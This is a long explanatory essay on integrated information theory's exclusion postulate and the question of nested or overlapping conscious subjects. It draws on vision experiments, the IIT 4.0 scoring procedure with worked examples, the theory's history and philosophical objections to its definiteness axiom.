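# Nested subjects and the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory

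## Subjects, parts and the question of overlap

Nested subjects are conscious beings, one of which lies wholly inside another. An example would be a brain region with its own experience inside a person who is also conscious. Most people assume that there are no nested subjects and that each waking human head holds exactly one subject. Many theories of consciousness do not guarantee this, because the structures to which they tie experience occur many times over in a brain and at several scales. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, explicitly rules out nested subjects through its exclusion postulate, under which only the most integrated of all overlapping sets of units is conscious. Various groupings of elements in a system have causal power over themselves, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory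 of Consciousness* identifies consciousness with the maximum of this power.

*Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (Lamme, 2006) describes a concrete case from vision research. Volunteers watched a stream of black and white letters at the centre of their gaze and reported the white vowels. The letters stood on a textured background, and square figures sometimes appeared in the texture around them. Half of the volunteers reported afterwards that they had seen no squares. Yet electrical, magnetic and blood-flow recordings showed that the squares had set off two-way signalling between several visual areas of the brain. This signalling stayed within the visual areas when people missed the squares, but when they reported them it had spread more widely, possibly into the frontal and parietal regions that support attention and report.

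If the local loops were enough for an experience of squares, it is unclear who had it. The volunteer may have had it and forgotten it before anyone asked, which Lamme thinks nobody can rule out. The visual areas may have had it instead, or both may have. It is also possible that the loops were not enough and there was no experience of squares. Lamme also borrows from an early version of Tononi's theory, in which several "complexes" (sets of strongly interacting elements) can exist at once. One complex would represent the letters and another the squares, and both representations would be conscious. This doesn't settle who had the experience, since a conscious representation might belong to the volunteer or to something smaller.

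### Experience, subject and unity

The word "consciousness" has two meanings that need to be distinguished here. The 2026 review *Consciousness in the Brain* defines phenomenal consciousness as the qualitative, first-person side of experience, such as what it is like to see a colour or feel a pain. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, decision, voluntary action and speech. The volunteers who missed the squares lacked access to them. It is disputed whether they also lacked experience of the squares, and asking them does not settle it, because answering requires access. From here on, "conscious" and "experience" have the phenomenal sense.

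A subject is whatever has an experience. Philosophers disagree about whether it is anything more than the experiences. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, contrasts two views. On the substantive view, associated with Descartes, the subject is a further thing that has or contains the experiences. On the deflationary view, associated with Hume, it is just a set of experiences related in the right way.

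Phenomenal unity, or co-consciousness, is the relation between experiences that occur together from one point of view. *When Counting Conscious Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) illustrates it with Proust's narrator, who tastes a madeleine, feels the warmth of the tea and remembers Combray. There is something it is like to have all these experiences at once, over and above having each. If one guest at a party tasted the cake and another felt the warmth of the tea, the same kinds of experience would occur with no unity between them.

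Unity in this sense holds at a single time, unlike personal identity, which is the relation (if there is one) that makes somebody the same person today as ten years ago. Total amnesia overnight might raise doubts about whether the person who wakes is the one who went to bed, but not about whether the taste and the warmth at breakfast are experienced together.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson define a subject by the unity of its experiences. If experiences A, B and C are each unified with the other two, there is one subject, with the experience A-with-B-with-C. If D is unified with nothing else, there is a second subject that experiences only D. A subject includes every experience in its bundle, so A-with-B is not a further subject when C belongs to the same bundle. Subjects in this sense are not the same as bodies, brains or persons, since two subjects could in principle occupy one body and coordinate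 well enough to operate as a single person.

The definition rules out nested experiences by stipulation, because it counts only maximal bundles, and no maximal bundle can contain another. It still allows bundles to overlap partially. If A were unified with B, and B with C, but A not with C, there would be two maximal bundles, and B would be in both. Some readers will find that pattern unintelligible, but excluding it requires an argument about unity.

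If the experience of squares was unified with the experience of letters, then it belonged to the volunteer who was looking for vowels, and the volunteer's attention or memory failed. If it was not unified with any of the volunteer's experience, it had its own subject.

Mørch restricts the question to systems that are conscious as wholes, each with one unified experience. This excludes trivial cases of overlap, such as a crowd that contains conscious people or a conscious brain that contains neurons. Nobody concludes from this alone that the crowd or each neuron has a point of view.

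### Disjoint, nested and partly overlapping systems

The substrate of an experience is the set of physical units, such as neurons or logic gates, on which it depends. A toy system of three units, A, B and C, contains seven candidate substrates: the three single units, the pairs AB, AC and BC, and the whole, ABC. Any two of these either share no units, overlap partially, or are nested, with one contained in the other.

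| Relation | Example | What the two share | Pairs of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | A and BC | Nothing | 6 |
| Nested | AB and ABC | All of the smaller one | 12 |
| Partly overlapping | AB and BC | Only B | 3 |

Three units form seven non-empty sets, and 15 of the 21 pairs of these sets overlap, counting nested sets as overlapping. In general, *n* units form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, so 20 neurons already give more than a million candidates. Most of these would not count as conscious on any theory. But a good candidate usually has near-copies, such as the same set without one neuron, that seem to qualify about as well. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of the many.

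The two complexes in Lamme's suggestion, one for the letters and one for the squares, could be disjoint. A rule against overlap would then not exclude two subjects in one head. A loop in the visual areas that lies inside a larger conscious system is a harder case, because the same neurons would belong to both.

### Shared parts and shared experiences

The claim that two subjects share an experience is stronger than the claim that two conscious systems share physical parts. Discussions of overlap often move from the weaker claim to the stronger one without distinguishing them.

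Mørch defines overlapping consciousness in the second way, as one subject having some, but not all, of the experiences that another subject has, where the shared experiences are numerically the same. Two people who look at a red wall do not thereby share an experience in this sense, because each has a separate experience of the same type, much as two readers may own separate copies of the same novel.

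Suppose that AB and BC, which share unit B, are both conscious. B's activity might contribute a patch of colour to each experience, and there could still be two patches, because B's contribution depends on A in AB and on C in BC. Similarly, two committees that share a member make two decisions. B might also contribute nothing that either subject feels. Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that if one defines subjects broadly enough to include their nonconscious processing, artificial or alien subjects could overlap through nonconscious machinery alone.

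So shared parts do not entail a shared experience. That inference needs a further premise, such as that B's activity fixes an experience by itself, whatever else B is connected to. The reverse inference is easier to justify. If every experience depends on some set of units, and a subject's substrate includes the units that each of its experiences depends on, then subjects that share an experience must also share units.

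The exclusion postulate is a rule about sets of units. It forbids AB and ABC from both being conscious, even if their experiences would be wholly separate. Mørch instead starts from the claim that no unified experience can contain a part unified in the same way as the whole, and infers that a physical system with unified consciousness should not have parts with unified consciousness either. But a visual area inside a person might have an experience of squares that is not part of the person's experience. A ban on nested experiences would not rule this out, which weakens the inference.

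### Theories that place experience in modules

Lamme's recurrent processing theory is one source of such candidates. When an image reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas at about 10 milliseconds per level, and these areas detect features such as colour, motion and faces. Lamme regards this sweep as unconscious however deep it goes, because it also occurs in anaesthetised animals. Higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, and the resulting loops group the features into organised figures. Activity spreads to the frontal regions only later, if at all, and this makes a report possible. In Mudrik, Boly and colleagues' *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (2025), Lamme proposes that the local loops "might already be sufficient" for a visual experience.

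Lamme argues for the loops partly by elimination. Masking experiments, in which a second stimulus makes the first invisible, show that neurons can be active even in frontal and parietal areas without any experience of the stimulus. This suggests that experience depends on two-way signalling rather than on which region is active. Loops also make connected neurons fire together, which is the condition for synapses to change, so unlike the forward sweep, they leave a lasting trace.

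Supporters of global workspace theory interpret the same state differently. They hold that information becomes conscious when a widely distributed system of neurons amplifies and broadcasts it to many specialised processors. They call activity confined to the visual areas "preconscious". Stanislas Dehaene, who presents the theory in Mudrik and colleagues, cites recordings from macaques that looked for a barely visible dot. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported the dot, while prefrontal neurons switched on sharply only when they did. Dehaene concludes that the visual areas cannot be the basis of conscious perception.

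That follows if the only experience at issue is the reporting animal's. If a visual area could have an experience of its own, we would expect strong visual activity without a report. Dehaene also says that it would count against the theory if participants experienced two incompatible contents at once. But this test would not detect a second subject in the visual areas, because the participant would never have that subject's experience.

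Lamme's critics raise the same difficulty. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* accepts strong evidence that loops may be necessary for experience, but objects that there could be no evidence, apart from the loops themselves, that they are sufficient. It also finds it contrary to common sense that people could have experiences of which they are wholly unaware. This second objection is much weaker if the unnoticed experience belongs to something other than the person, but that adds a subject that nobody can ask about its experience.

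Kozuch, in *A new low*, describes the theory's loops as necessary and sufficient for visual consciousness only if certain background conditions hold. Kozuch adds that the theory has recently lost ground to its rivals, though they now face contrary evidence too. If the background conditions include the state of the rest of the brain, the loops may determine whether an experience occurs without being the thing that has it.

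The neuroscientist Semir Zeki goes further than Lamme and assigns a separate "micro-consciousness" to each visual attribute. His evidence is that people perceive colour about 40 milliseconds before form and about 80 milliseconds before direction of motion (Zeki 2015, *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain*). If so, a colour is briefly conscious before the matching movement is. *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, a 2014 study, found asynchrony even within a single attribute, and raised the question of how small a circuit could have a micro-consciousness. People with Riddoch syndrome consciously detect fast movement in an otherwise blind part of the visual field, which suggests that the motion area V5 can support conscious perception without input from the primary visual area V1 or a return path to it. This is evidence against any version of the loop theory that requires a loop between V5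 and V1.

However, different arrival times do not show that there are different subjects. One subject could experience the colour first and the movement a moment later, and the measurements come from the judgements of whole people. Not every attribute looks separable, either. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* argues that diffuse colour can be conscious without form, but that form is never conscious without some surface quality such as colour. Zeki's scheme ends in a single unified consciousness, and *The Easy Part of the Hard Problem* takes the levels below it to be observers within observers, each with its own timing. On that reading the micro-consciousnesses are nested subjects, though a more modest reading is that they are contents being combined into a single experience.

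Two broader views imply candidate subjects at other scales. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on what a system does, such as its computations, rather than what it is made of, so a part or a group that did the same things would qualify. Panpsychism holds that fundamental things such as particles have some simple form of experience, so every neuron would contain candidates unless the particles lose their own experience when they combine.

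### One, several or no definite number

When considering a visual area inside a person, a theorist can select one candidate subject and disqualify whatever overlaps it, as the exclusion postulate does. The theorist must then explain why a system should lose its experience because an overlapping system scores higher. Alternatively, the theorist can accept several subjects, and must then explain how their experiences are related and why the person notices only one.

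Schwitzgebel and Nelson defend a third position, that there may be no definite number of subjects. They imagine a workspace that feeds seven processes in two clusters, one of three and one of four. Some information reaches all seven processes, some reaches a single cluster, and some reaches just one process in each cluster. The wiring doesn't determine whether the system holds one subject with patchy access or two subjects that share some information, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson see no reason why some other fact must settle it.

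## How integrated information theory selects one subject

Integrated information theory implies a definite number of subjects. Its current version, IIT 4.0, includes a procedure for sorting any finite set of units into conscious systems that share no units. The procedure uses the present state of each unit and the probabilities with which the units affect one another. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets it out in full. Nobody can run the procedure on a brain, because the number of candidate systems and of ways to cut them grows too fast as units are added, so the published examples have a handful of simulated units.

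### Axioms and postulates

IIT starts from experience and works back to what a physical system must be like to account for it. Albantakis and colleagues take it as beyond doubt that experience exists, and list five further properties that they think every conceivable experience has. These properties are the axioms, and each has a matching postulate that turns it into a requirement on the substrate. IIT links the axioms to the postulates by defining physical existence as cause–effect power, the ability to undergo changes and bring them about.

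| Property | Axiom: every experience | Postulate: the substrate |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | has units that can undergo and cause changes |
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | has cause–effect power over itself |
| Information | is this specific one | has a specific state, with a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | is one whole | has its power as a whole, not as separate parts |
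| Exclusion | is definite, containing neither more nor less than it does | consists of a definite set of units |
| Composition | has a structure | has subsets whose causes and effects form a structure |

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate exclusion with the example of waking up in a bedroom. The experience includes the whole scene in front of the person, not just its left half, but it does not include the wall behind the person's head. The substrate must therefore have a definite border too, but the axiom does not specify where that border lies. To locate it, IIT adds the principle of maximal existence: among candidates that compete for the same units, the one that exists is the one that exists the most. Much of the dispute about exclusion concerns this extra assumption.

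Under IIT, satisfying the postulates is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. A set of units that satisfies them is a complex, and every complex, however small, has an experience.

### Scoring a candidate system

The procedure begins with a table of transition probabilities, which gives the probability of moving from each possible state of the units to every other state, or staying in the same one, in one time step. Three on–off units have eight joint states, so their table has 64 entries. The probabilities must be found by setting the units to each state in turn and recording what follows, because correlations found by passive observation may not be causal. IIT also assumes that time runs in discrete steps and that, given the present state of the whole, each unit updates independently of the others.

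Next, one picks a candidate set of units and treats everything outside it as background. The background influences what the candidate does, but that influence should not be counted as the candidate's own. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, hold the outside units in their current state throughout the analysis. Albantakis and colleagues, whose paper came out eight months later, do this only for effects. A cause lies one step in the past, when the outside units may have been in a different state, so for causes they work out how probable each earlier state of those units was, given the present state of all units, and average over those earlier states.

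The score itself builds on intrinsic information, which measures how far the candidate's present state constrains its own next state and its own previous state. Let s be the present state, e a possible next state and c a possible previous state. Then:

Effect: ii(s, e) = p(e | s) × log₂[ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

Cause: ii(s, c) = p(c | s) × log₂[ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

In the effect formula, p(e | s) is the probability that e follows s, and p(e) is the probability of e if all present states of the candidate were equally likely. The logarithm is the informativeness, which measures how much more probable e is given the present state than by chance. The factor in front is the selectivity, which measures how far the probability concentrates on e instead of spreading over other states. The cause formula has the same form. In it, p(s | c) is the probability that c leads to s, p(s) is the average of this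 probability over all possible previous states, and p(c | s) is the probability that c came before s, calculated with Bayes' rule and equal prior weight on every previous state. Intrinsic information is measured in intrinsic bits, or ibits. IIT keeps only the next state and the previous state with the highest intrinsic information, here written e′ and c′.

Suppose two units, P and Q, each copy the other's last state without error, and both are on. Both will certainly be on at the next step, a state that has a probability of 1/4 by chance. The effect information is therefore 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 ibits, and the cause information is the same. Suppose the system also includes a third unit, R, that flips a fair coin at every step. Any particular next state of the three units now has a probability of at most 1/2, against 1/8 by chance. The informativeness is still 2, but the selectivity drops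 to 1/2, so the product is 1 ibit. Adding a unit can lower a system's score, which gives the theory a way to exclude noisy neighbouring units.

Marshall and colleagues measured the same effect in a network of four deterministic units, which had 4 ibits of cause information and 4 of effect information. When they made one unit go to its expected state only 60% of the time, both values fell to just under 2. When they instead gave two units the same input–output rule, the network stayed deterministic, but two different previous states could now have led to the present one, a defect IIT calls degeneracy. The cause information fell to 1.5 and the effect information to 3.

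### Cutting at the weakest link

Intrinsic information does not yet show that the candidate is one system. Two unconnected pairs like P and Q would together score 4 ibits. IIT therefore cuts the candidate and measures what it loses. A partition, θ, divides the units into two or more parts and severs each part's inputs, its outputs or both. Severing a connection means replacing its signal with noise, so that the receiving unit gets every possible input with equal probability. The losses are:

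Effect: φe(θ) = p(e′ | s) × log₂[ p(e′ | s) / pθ(e′ | s) ]

Cause: φc(θ) = p(c′ | s) × log₂[ p(s | c′) / pθ(s | c′) ]

Here pθ is the probability after the cut, and any negative result counts as zero. The system's integrated information for that cut is the smaller of the two:

φs(θ) = min{ φc(θ), φe(θ) }

The theory takes the smaller value because it holds that nothing exists more than the least it exists. This is the principle of minimal existence, a companion to the principle of maximal existence. A system must have both causes and effects within itself, so it is only as integrated as the weaker of the two.

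The same principle sends the theorist to the weakest link among all possible cuts. Simply picking the cut with the smallest loss would tend to favour slicing off a single unit, since this severs few connections. IIT instead divides each loss by N(θ), the largest loss that the cut could cause in any system of that many units. Marshall and colleagues prove that this equals the number of possible connections the cut severs. The partition with the lowest ratio φs(θ)/N(θ) is the minimum partition, θ′, and the system integrated information is the undivided loss at that cut:

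φs = φs(θ′)

For P and Q, cutting one connection makes the expected state half as likely, a loss of 1 ibit. Cutting both loses 2 ibits. Both cuts lose 1 ibit per connection, and the rule breaks the tie by taking the cut with the larger loss, so φs is 2. If P drove Q and Q sent nothing back, cutting Q's outputs would lose nothing, and φs would be zero. Every purely feed-forward network, however elaborate, has a φs of zero for the same reason.

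A fault line is a division at which the parts interact weakly, or in one direction only, so that cutting there costs little. Marshall and colleagues compared three networks of four moderately noisy units that differed only in the strengths of their connections:

| Network | Minimum partition | φs | Share of intrinsic information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric ring | AB from CD, or AD from BC | 0.34 | 48% |
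| Two tight pairs | AB from CD | 0.15 | 21% |
| Tight trio, loosely attached fourth unit | ABC from D, one way | 0.06 | 10% |

All the units in these networks are connected to each other to some degree, but uneven connection lowers the score. In the larger examples, fault lines mostly determine where one complex ends and another begins.

### The contest for shared units

So far the procedure has given a score to each candidate separately. In most networks many overlapping candidates have a positive φs, and this is where exclusion applies. Write U for the full set of units under consideration. Then:

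S* = the subset S of U with the largest φs(S)

S* is a complex. The procedure removes its units from U, which rules out every candidate that shares a unit with S*, and then searches the remaining units for the next maximum. It stops when no units remain or it finds no further complex. The removed units still count as background for later candidates.

Albantakis and colleagues apply the procedure to three noisy units, a, B and C, where a lowercase letter means the unit is off and a capital means it is on. The procedure selects the pair aB, which has the highest φs at 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the full trio aBC and 0.04 for the single unit a. It then excludes the five other candidates that share a unit with aB (a, B, aC, BC and aBC), which leaves only C to be considered on its own.

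The preprint of the same paper (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gave 0.06 for a, but the same values as the published version for aB and aBC. The new treatment of outside units probably explains the difference. It cannot affect aBC, which has no units outside it, whereas a has two. The same system has the highest value in both versions, but if the values were closer, such a technical choice could change which system the theory identifies as conscious.

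IIT treats all the losing systems alike, whether they are subsets of the winner (such as a), supersets (such as aBC), or partial overlaps (such as BC), which Marshall and colleagues call "parasets". Exclusion is therefore broader than a rule against nesting, which would not apply to aB and BC because neither contains the other. Under exclusion, either a large system or one of its parts can deprive the other of experience.

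Lamme's unseen squares illustrate the second point. The loops in the visual areas and a larger system containing them could both have a positive φs. If the larger system scores higher, the loops have no experience of their own, though their activity may contribute to the larger system's experience. If the loops score higher, the larger system is not conscious, though its remaining parts might still form a conscious system without them. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, expect the highest-scoring system in a human brain, the "main complex", to lie mainly in the rear and central parts of the cortex. They predict that local activity in the early sensory areas within it can support simple experiences without any wider broadcast. If they are right, a volunteer could have experienced the squares without being able to report them, and there would be no need to posit a second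 subject.

### Eight units, three complexes

A larger example from Marshall and colleagues shows what happens after the first winner is selected. It has eight units, each of which tends to follow the weighted sum of its inputs. Six of them, A to F, are moderately noisy. When all the inputs to one of these units agree, it follows them about 88% of the time. The other two, G and H, are much noisier and do so only about 55% of the time.

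A, B, C, D and E form a cluster, with strong connections running round in a loop and weaker ones between the other pairs. F takes most of its input from itself. G and H take most of theirs from each other. Weak connections join these three groups. The eight units form 255 candidate systems, and the search runs as follows:

| Round | Candidates left | Winner | φs | Other candidates removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
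| 1 | 255 | F | 0.49 | 127 |
| 2 | 127 | ABCDE | 0.12 | 123 |
| 3 | 3 | GH | 0.06 | 2 |

F scores four times as high as ABCDE, but they can both be complexes because they share no units. Exclusion sets no minimum score and compares a system only with those that overlap it. ABCDE therefore has to score higher than systems such as its subset CDE, its superset ABCDEG and the paraset ABH. In the paper's words, what matters about a system's φs is "only whether or not it is maximal", not its absolute value.

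Fault lines explain why the border encloses only these five units. Marshall and colleagues built the cluster up one unit at a time, from A to AB, ABC, ABCD and ABCDE. Intrinsic information rose at every step, but φs stayed low for the first four systems because an unfinished loop always has an end that a one-way cut can detach without severing any strong connection. When E closed the loop, no such cut remained and φs jumped. Adding F, G or H to the five created a new fault line, and φs fell.

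The preprint and the published paper both give these same figures. But both hold the outside units fixed throughout, so the values might shift a little under the final treatment of causes in IIT 4.0.

The example also shows that exclusion guarantees only that no unit belongs to two subjects. One head, or even one connected network, can still contain several subjects. The eight units all influence each other to some degree, but if the theory is correct, they form three conscious systems, one of which is a single unit connected to itself.

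### Why φs decides, and not Φ

IIT first uses φs, which measures how irreducible a system is, to determine which systems are complexes. It then uses a similarly named quantity, the structured information Φ, to measure how much consciousness each complex has.

To compute Φ, one examines every subset of the complex. A subset counts as a distinction if it has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect within the complex, and both agree with the cause and effect of the complex as a whole. Distinctions form relations where their causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same states. Each distinction and relation has its own φ value, and Φ is the sum of these values. IIT identifies the experience with the whole structure of distinctions and relations.

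One system can have a much lower Φ than another even if its φs is equal or higher. Albantakis and colleagues describe three-unit devices that count to eight and behave identically from the outside. Two of them have a φs of 2 ibits, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other a Φ of 3.64. In another example, a ring of six units, each copying the one before it, has a φs of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65, because it has no distinctions that involve more than one unit. A more densely connected network of five units has a lower φs, 1.1, and a higher Φ, 22.26.

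These last two networks are separate examples and do not compete. But if two systems with such values shared a unit, the ring would be selected, and the system that would have had the richer experience would have none. The formalism allows this. "The one that exists the most" therefore means the one that is hardest to cut, rather than the one that would be most conscious. This matters for any argument for exclusion that appeals to the idea that the greater consciousness takes precedence over the lesser.

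### The choice of grain

The examples assume that the units are already chosen. In a brain they might be molecules, neurons, groups of neurons or whole regions, and one step of time might last a millisecond or a second. Systems at different scales can overlap too. If the same piece of cortex formed both a conscious system of neurons and a conscious system of neuron groups, two subjects would be in exactly the same place.

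IIT rules this out with the same principle. In theory, one computes φs at every grain and selects the grain with the highest value. Larger units can yield a higher φs than smaller ones because a group of noisy parts can behave more reliably than any of its members. One defines such a "macro" unit by choosing a set of smaller units and a rule that assigns each of their joint states to a state of the group. The rule may also cover several time steps.

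The choice has consequences that are in principle observable. Tononi and Boly consider the possibility that the units in the human brain are minicolumns, narrow columns of connected neurons, with time steps of about 30 milliseconds. If so, a neuron that fired slightly earlier or later would affect the rest of the brain, but it would change experience only if it changed the state of its whole minicolumn.

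The units themselves must also satisfy the postulates, with one relaxation. A macro unit has to be integrated. Otherwise, one could build a conscious system out of groups that are not really units, which Albantakis and colleagues describe as making "something out of nothing". It must also be maximal within itself, meaning that its φs, when scored as if it were a candidate system, is higher than that of any system formed from some of its parts. But its φs does not have to be higher than that of the larger systems that contain it.

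Without the relaxation, units would have to meet the same maximality requirement as a complex. Because a complex overlaps every one of its units, the complex and its units could then never both qualify. IIT avoids this by treating units as constituents, which have no experience of their own. A neuron group inside a conscious brain can therefore be a real unit of a subject without being a subject itself.

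### Extrinsic entities and ontological dust

A system excluded because it overlaps with one that has a higher φs may still be highly integrated. Albantakis and colleagues describe a six-unit network with a φs of 0.15 that contains a four-unit subset with a φs of 0.27. To an outside observer, the six units behave as a whole almost as much as the four do, and their rich internal structure could support complex behaviour. But the six are not a complex, because the four form one and the remaining two form another with a low φs.

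Tononi and Boly call systems like the six-unit network extrinsic entities. They are more integrated than most of the systems that overlap them, but they are not absolute maxima. Likely examples are the heart, the liver, the whole brain, the whole human body, apples, tables, planets and stars. A complex, by contrast, is an intrinsic entity, which exists for itself. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) calls this distinction "the great divide of being" and concludes that a person's body does not exist in the absolute sense, because it contains the person's main complex, which scores higher.

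According to the theory, bodies and tables can be seen and handled, but they exist only for something else, a conscious observer. This is a much stronger claim than that they are not conscious. Someone could accept that tables have no experience and still see no reason to think they exist to a lesser degree.

The exclusion postulate selects many systems that hardly look like subjects. After the recursive search finds the main complex, it divides the remaining units into complexes as well. Some of these may be single units, which Albantakis and colleagues call monads. A brain would contain a vast number of these mini-complexes outside the main one. Tononi and Boly call them "ontological dust" and write that they would not be conscious "in any meaningful way".

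That qualification is about degree. If the postulates are sufficient for consciousness, each speck of dust has some experience, though with very little structure. A complex of *n* on–off units has at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, so a single unit has at most one. According to IIT, then, a waking head contains one large subject surrounded by a multitude of minute ones, and no two of these subjects share a unit. This differs from the common-sense view that there is exactly one subject there, although the theory can explain why nobody notices the rest.

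### Ties

The principle of maximal existence selects a candidate only if it has a higher φs than the candidates it overlaps with. Two overlapping candidates can have exactly the same φs, especially in networks with a symmetrical design. According to Marshall and colleagues, neither is then definite, they exclude each other, and the search continues without them.

The appendix to the preprint by Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022) specifies which candidates the algorithm removes next. When a single candidate wins, the algorithm removes everything that overlaps it. When overlapping candidates tie, it removes only the tied candidates, so other systems that overlap them stay in the search and can still win.

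In a symmetric chain where A and C each have two-way connections with B but none with each other, AB and BC are mirror images and must have the same φs. Suppose it is 0.20, while ABC has 0.10, B has 0.05 and the rest have less. AB and BC tie for the highest score, and because they share B, both are excluded. ABC has the highest remaining score, so the whole chain is a complex, even though it contains two systems that each score twice as high. If B alone had ranked next instead of ABC, B would be a complex, and A and C, which tie but do not overlap, could be complexes too.

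If the connections between A and B become very slightly stronger, so that AB scores 0.201, there is no longer a tie. AB has the highest score, so the exclusion postulate rules out BC and ABC, which overlap with it, and C is left by itself. This tiny change replaces a subject of three units with a subject of two.

This result fits badly with the principle behind it. If what exists is what exists the most, it is odd that ABC exists because two systems with higher φs ruled each other out. Albantakis and colleagues are careful to say only that having a higher φs than every overlapping system is sufficient for being a complex, and the chain shows that it isn't necessary. Exact ties are presumably rare in living tissue, where no two connections have precisely the same strength, but they may be common in artificial networks.

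Keeping both AB and BC would let B belong to two subjects, which exclusion forbids. Choosing one of them at random would make the border of a subject arbitrary. Kyumin Moon's *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* (2019) discusses the general difficulty. IIT identifies every experience with one definite structure and uses maximality to find it. When several candidates tie for the maximum, the exclusion postulate does not determine which structure, and hence which experience, exists. The preprint by Albantakis and colleagues cites Moon for an argument that tied systems should be excluded.

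IIT resolves ties within a single system differently. If two next states or two previous states have the same intrinsic information, IIT selects the one that gives the higher φs. If φs is also tied, it selects the one that gives the higher Φ. If Φ is tied too, Albantakis and colleagues expect the resulting structures to be identical from the inside, so the choice between them would not affect the experience. The different treatment makes sense because the tied states belong to the same set of units, so the border of the subject is not in question.

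### How the ban on overlap entered the theory

The earliest versions of IIT allowed conscious systems to overlap. Tononi's 2004 paper, *An information integration theory of consciousness*, discarded a set of elements only if it lay inside a larger set with higher integrated information (φ). Balduzzi and Tononi kept this rule in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), which defines a complex as a set with a positive φ that "is not contained in some larger set with strictly higher" φ. A complex is a main complex if all its subsets have lower φ.

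Under this definition, a large system could rule out its parts as complexes, but a part could not rule out the large system. The scores from the three-unit example show how this differs from IIT 4.0, although the older versions measured φ differently. The trio aBC, with a score of 0.13, would be a complex because no larger set contains it. The pair aB, with 0.17, would also be a complex because the larger set that contains it has a lower score. The result would be two nested complexes, compared with one under IIT 4.0. In the symmetric chain, AB, BC and ABC would all qualify.

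Balduzzi and Tononi regarded the nested systems as more than a by-product of the calculation. They held that a complex, and only a complex, forms a single entity that generates integrated information. Under these early versions of the theory, Lamme's complexes for the letters and the squares could have overlapped.

The full ban came with the third version of the theory, which Tononi introduced in 2012 and Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi worked out in 2014. This was also the first version to present the axioms and postulates explicitly. *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* (2016) states the new rule as a formula. A system keeps its Φ if it is higher than the Φ of every system that overlaps it, and otherwise its Φ is zero. The paper justifies this as a way to avoid counting causes and effects twice, since a mechanism should contribute to only one structure.

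The quantity used to select the subject has also changed. The 2008 version used φ, which took only causes into account. The third version used Φ, which then depended on the whole structure of distinctions and on how much of it a cut would destroy. IIT 4.0 uses φs and again selects the complex before working out its structure. Because one system can score higher than another on one measure and lower on a different one, two versions of IIT can agree that subjects cannot overlap and still disagree about which of the overlapping systems is the subject.

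## The case for the exclusion postulate and its gaps

For its first eight years IIT did without a full ban on overlap, so the ban needs a defence of its own. Its proponents argue for it from the nature of experience, with the help of a general principle about existence:

1. Every experience is definite. It contains all that it contains, neither less nor more.
2. The substrate of an experience must therefore be definite too, with certain units in it and all others outside.
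3. Where several candidates compete for the same units, only the one that exists the most exists.
4. A candidate's φs measures how much it exists as one system.
5. So a candidate that overlaps a complex with a higher φs does not exist as a subject.

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, call the axioms self-evident truths about experience and the postulates unproven assumptions about the physical world. Tononi and Boly likewise grant that denying a postulate does not lead to absurdity, since anyone can consider a system with arbitrary borders. So the argument can show at most that the exclusion postulate is a better assumption than its rivals.

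### Whether experience is definite

Tononi and Boly support the axiom by testing what one can conceive. One can imagine an experience that contains more than one's present experience, such as a visual field that extends to the back of the head. That experience would also be definite, because it would contain exactly what it contained. They cannot conceive of an experience that is not all that it is.

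Read this way, the axiom is hard to deny, but the same is true of a shopping bag, which contains all that it contains, neither less nor more, and may still have a smaller bag inside it. Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, makes a similar complaint about the information axiom, under which every experience is the particular way it is. Bayne points out that every toaster is also the particular way it is. The two axioms are easy to confuse, and Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2024) cover the difference in the frequently asked questions of the *Integrated Information Theory Wiki*. Roughly, information concerns which experience someone has, and exclusion concerns how much that experience includes.

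Bayne objects that the exclusion axiom is either uninformative or open to doubt. Proponents of IIT illustrate it with contents that are clearly present, such as a body on a bed, and contents that are clearly absent, such as one's blood pressure. Every theory of consciousness accepts that both sorts exist. This leaves room for contents that are neither clearly present nor clearly absent, much as some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly short. If the axiom rules these out, it constrains theories, but it is no longer self-evident, and several philosophers reject it. In Bayne's example, the experience of seeing a tiger might represent exactly 78 stripes, but it seems more likely to leave the number somewhat open.

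Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, in which someone glances at a speckled hen without counting the speckles. Mørch suggests IIT could respond that the viewer definitely has an experience, and that its content is an indefinite number of speckles, perhaps between 100 and 200. The viewer is not in a state between an experience of 150 speckles and an experience of 151. The sentence "between 100 and 200 people came" is definite in the same way. I think this reply works for the hen and the tiger, because the axiom IIT needs is about the border of the experience, not the precision of what it represents.

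Peripheral vision is a harder case because people are often unsure whether they experience an object at the edge of the visual field at all, which is a question about the border of experience. Mørch suggests that IIT could appeal to the difference between phenomenal and access consciousness. There may be a definite fact about whether the object is in the experience, even if the person cannot retrieve it for memory or judgement. That may be true, but introspective judgement depends on access, so introspection can't confirm that a fact beyond access is definite. The reply therefore keeps the axiom true but not self-evident.

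IIT's proponents have also applied the axiom to time. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?*, Tononi and Koch (2015) hold that experience flows at a definite speed, with each moment lasting a hundred milliseconds or so. Bayne objects that elsewhere they let this duration vary from a few tens to a few hundred milliseconds, which makes it an odd candidate for an essential feature. People are also poor judges of fine timing, and may have direct access only to the order of the things they experience, not to how long the experiences last. Tononi and Koch's paper is more cautious about the axioms in general than the 2014 paper, and leaves open whether the five are valid and complete.

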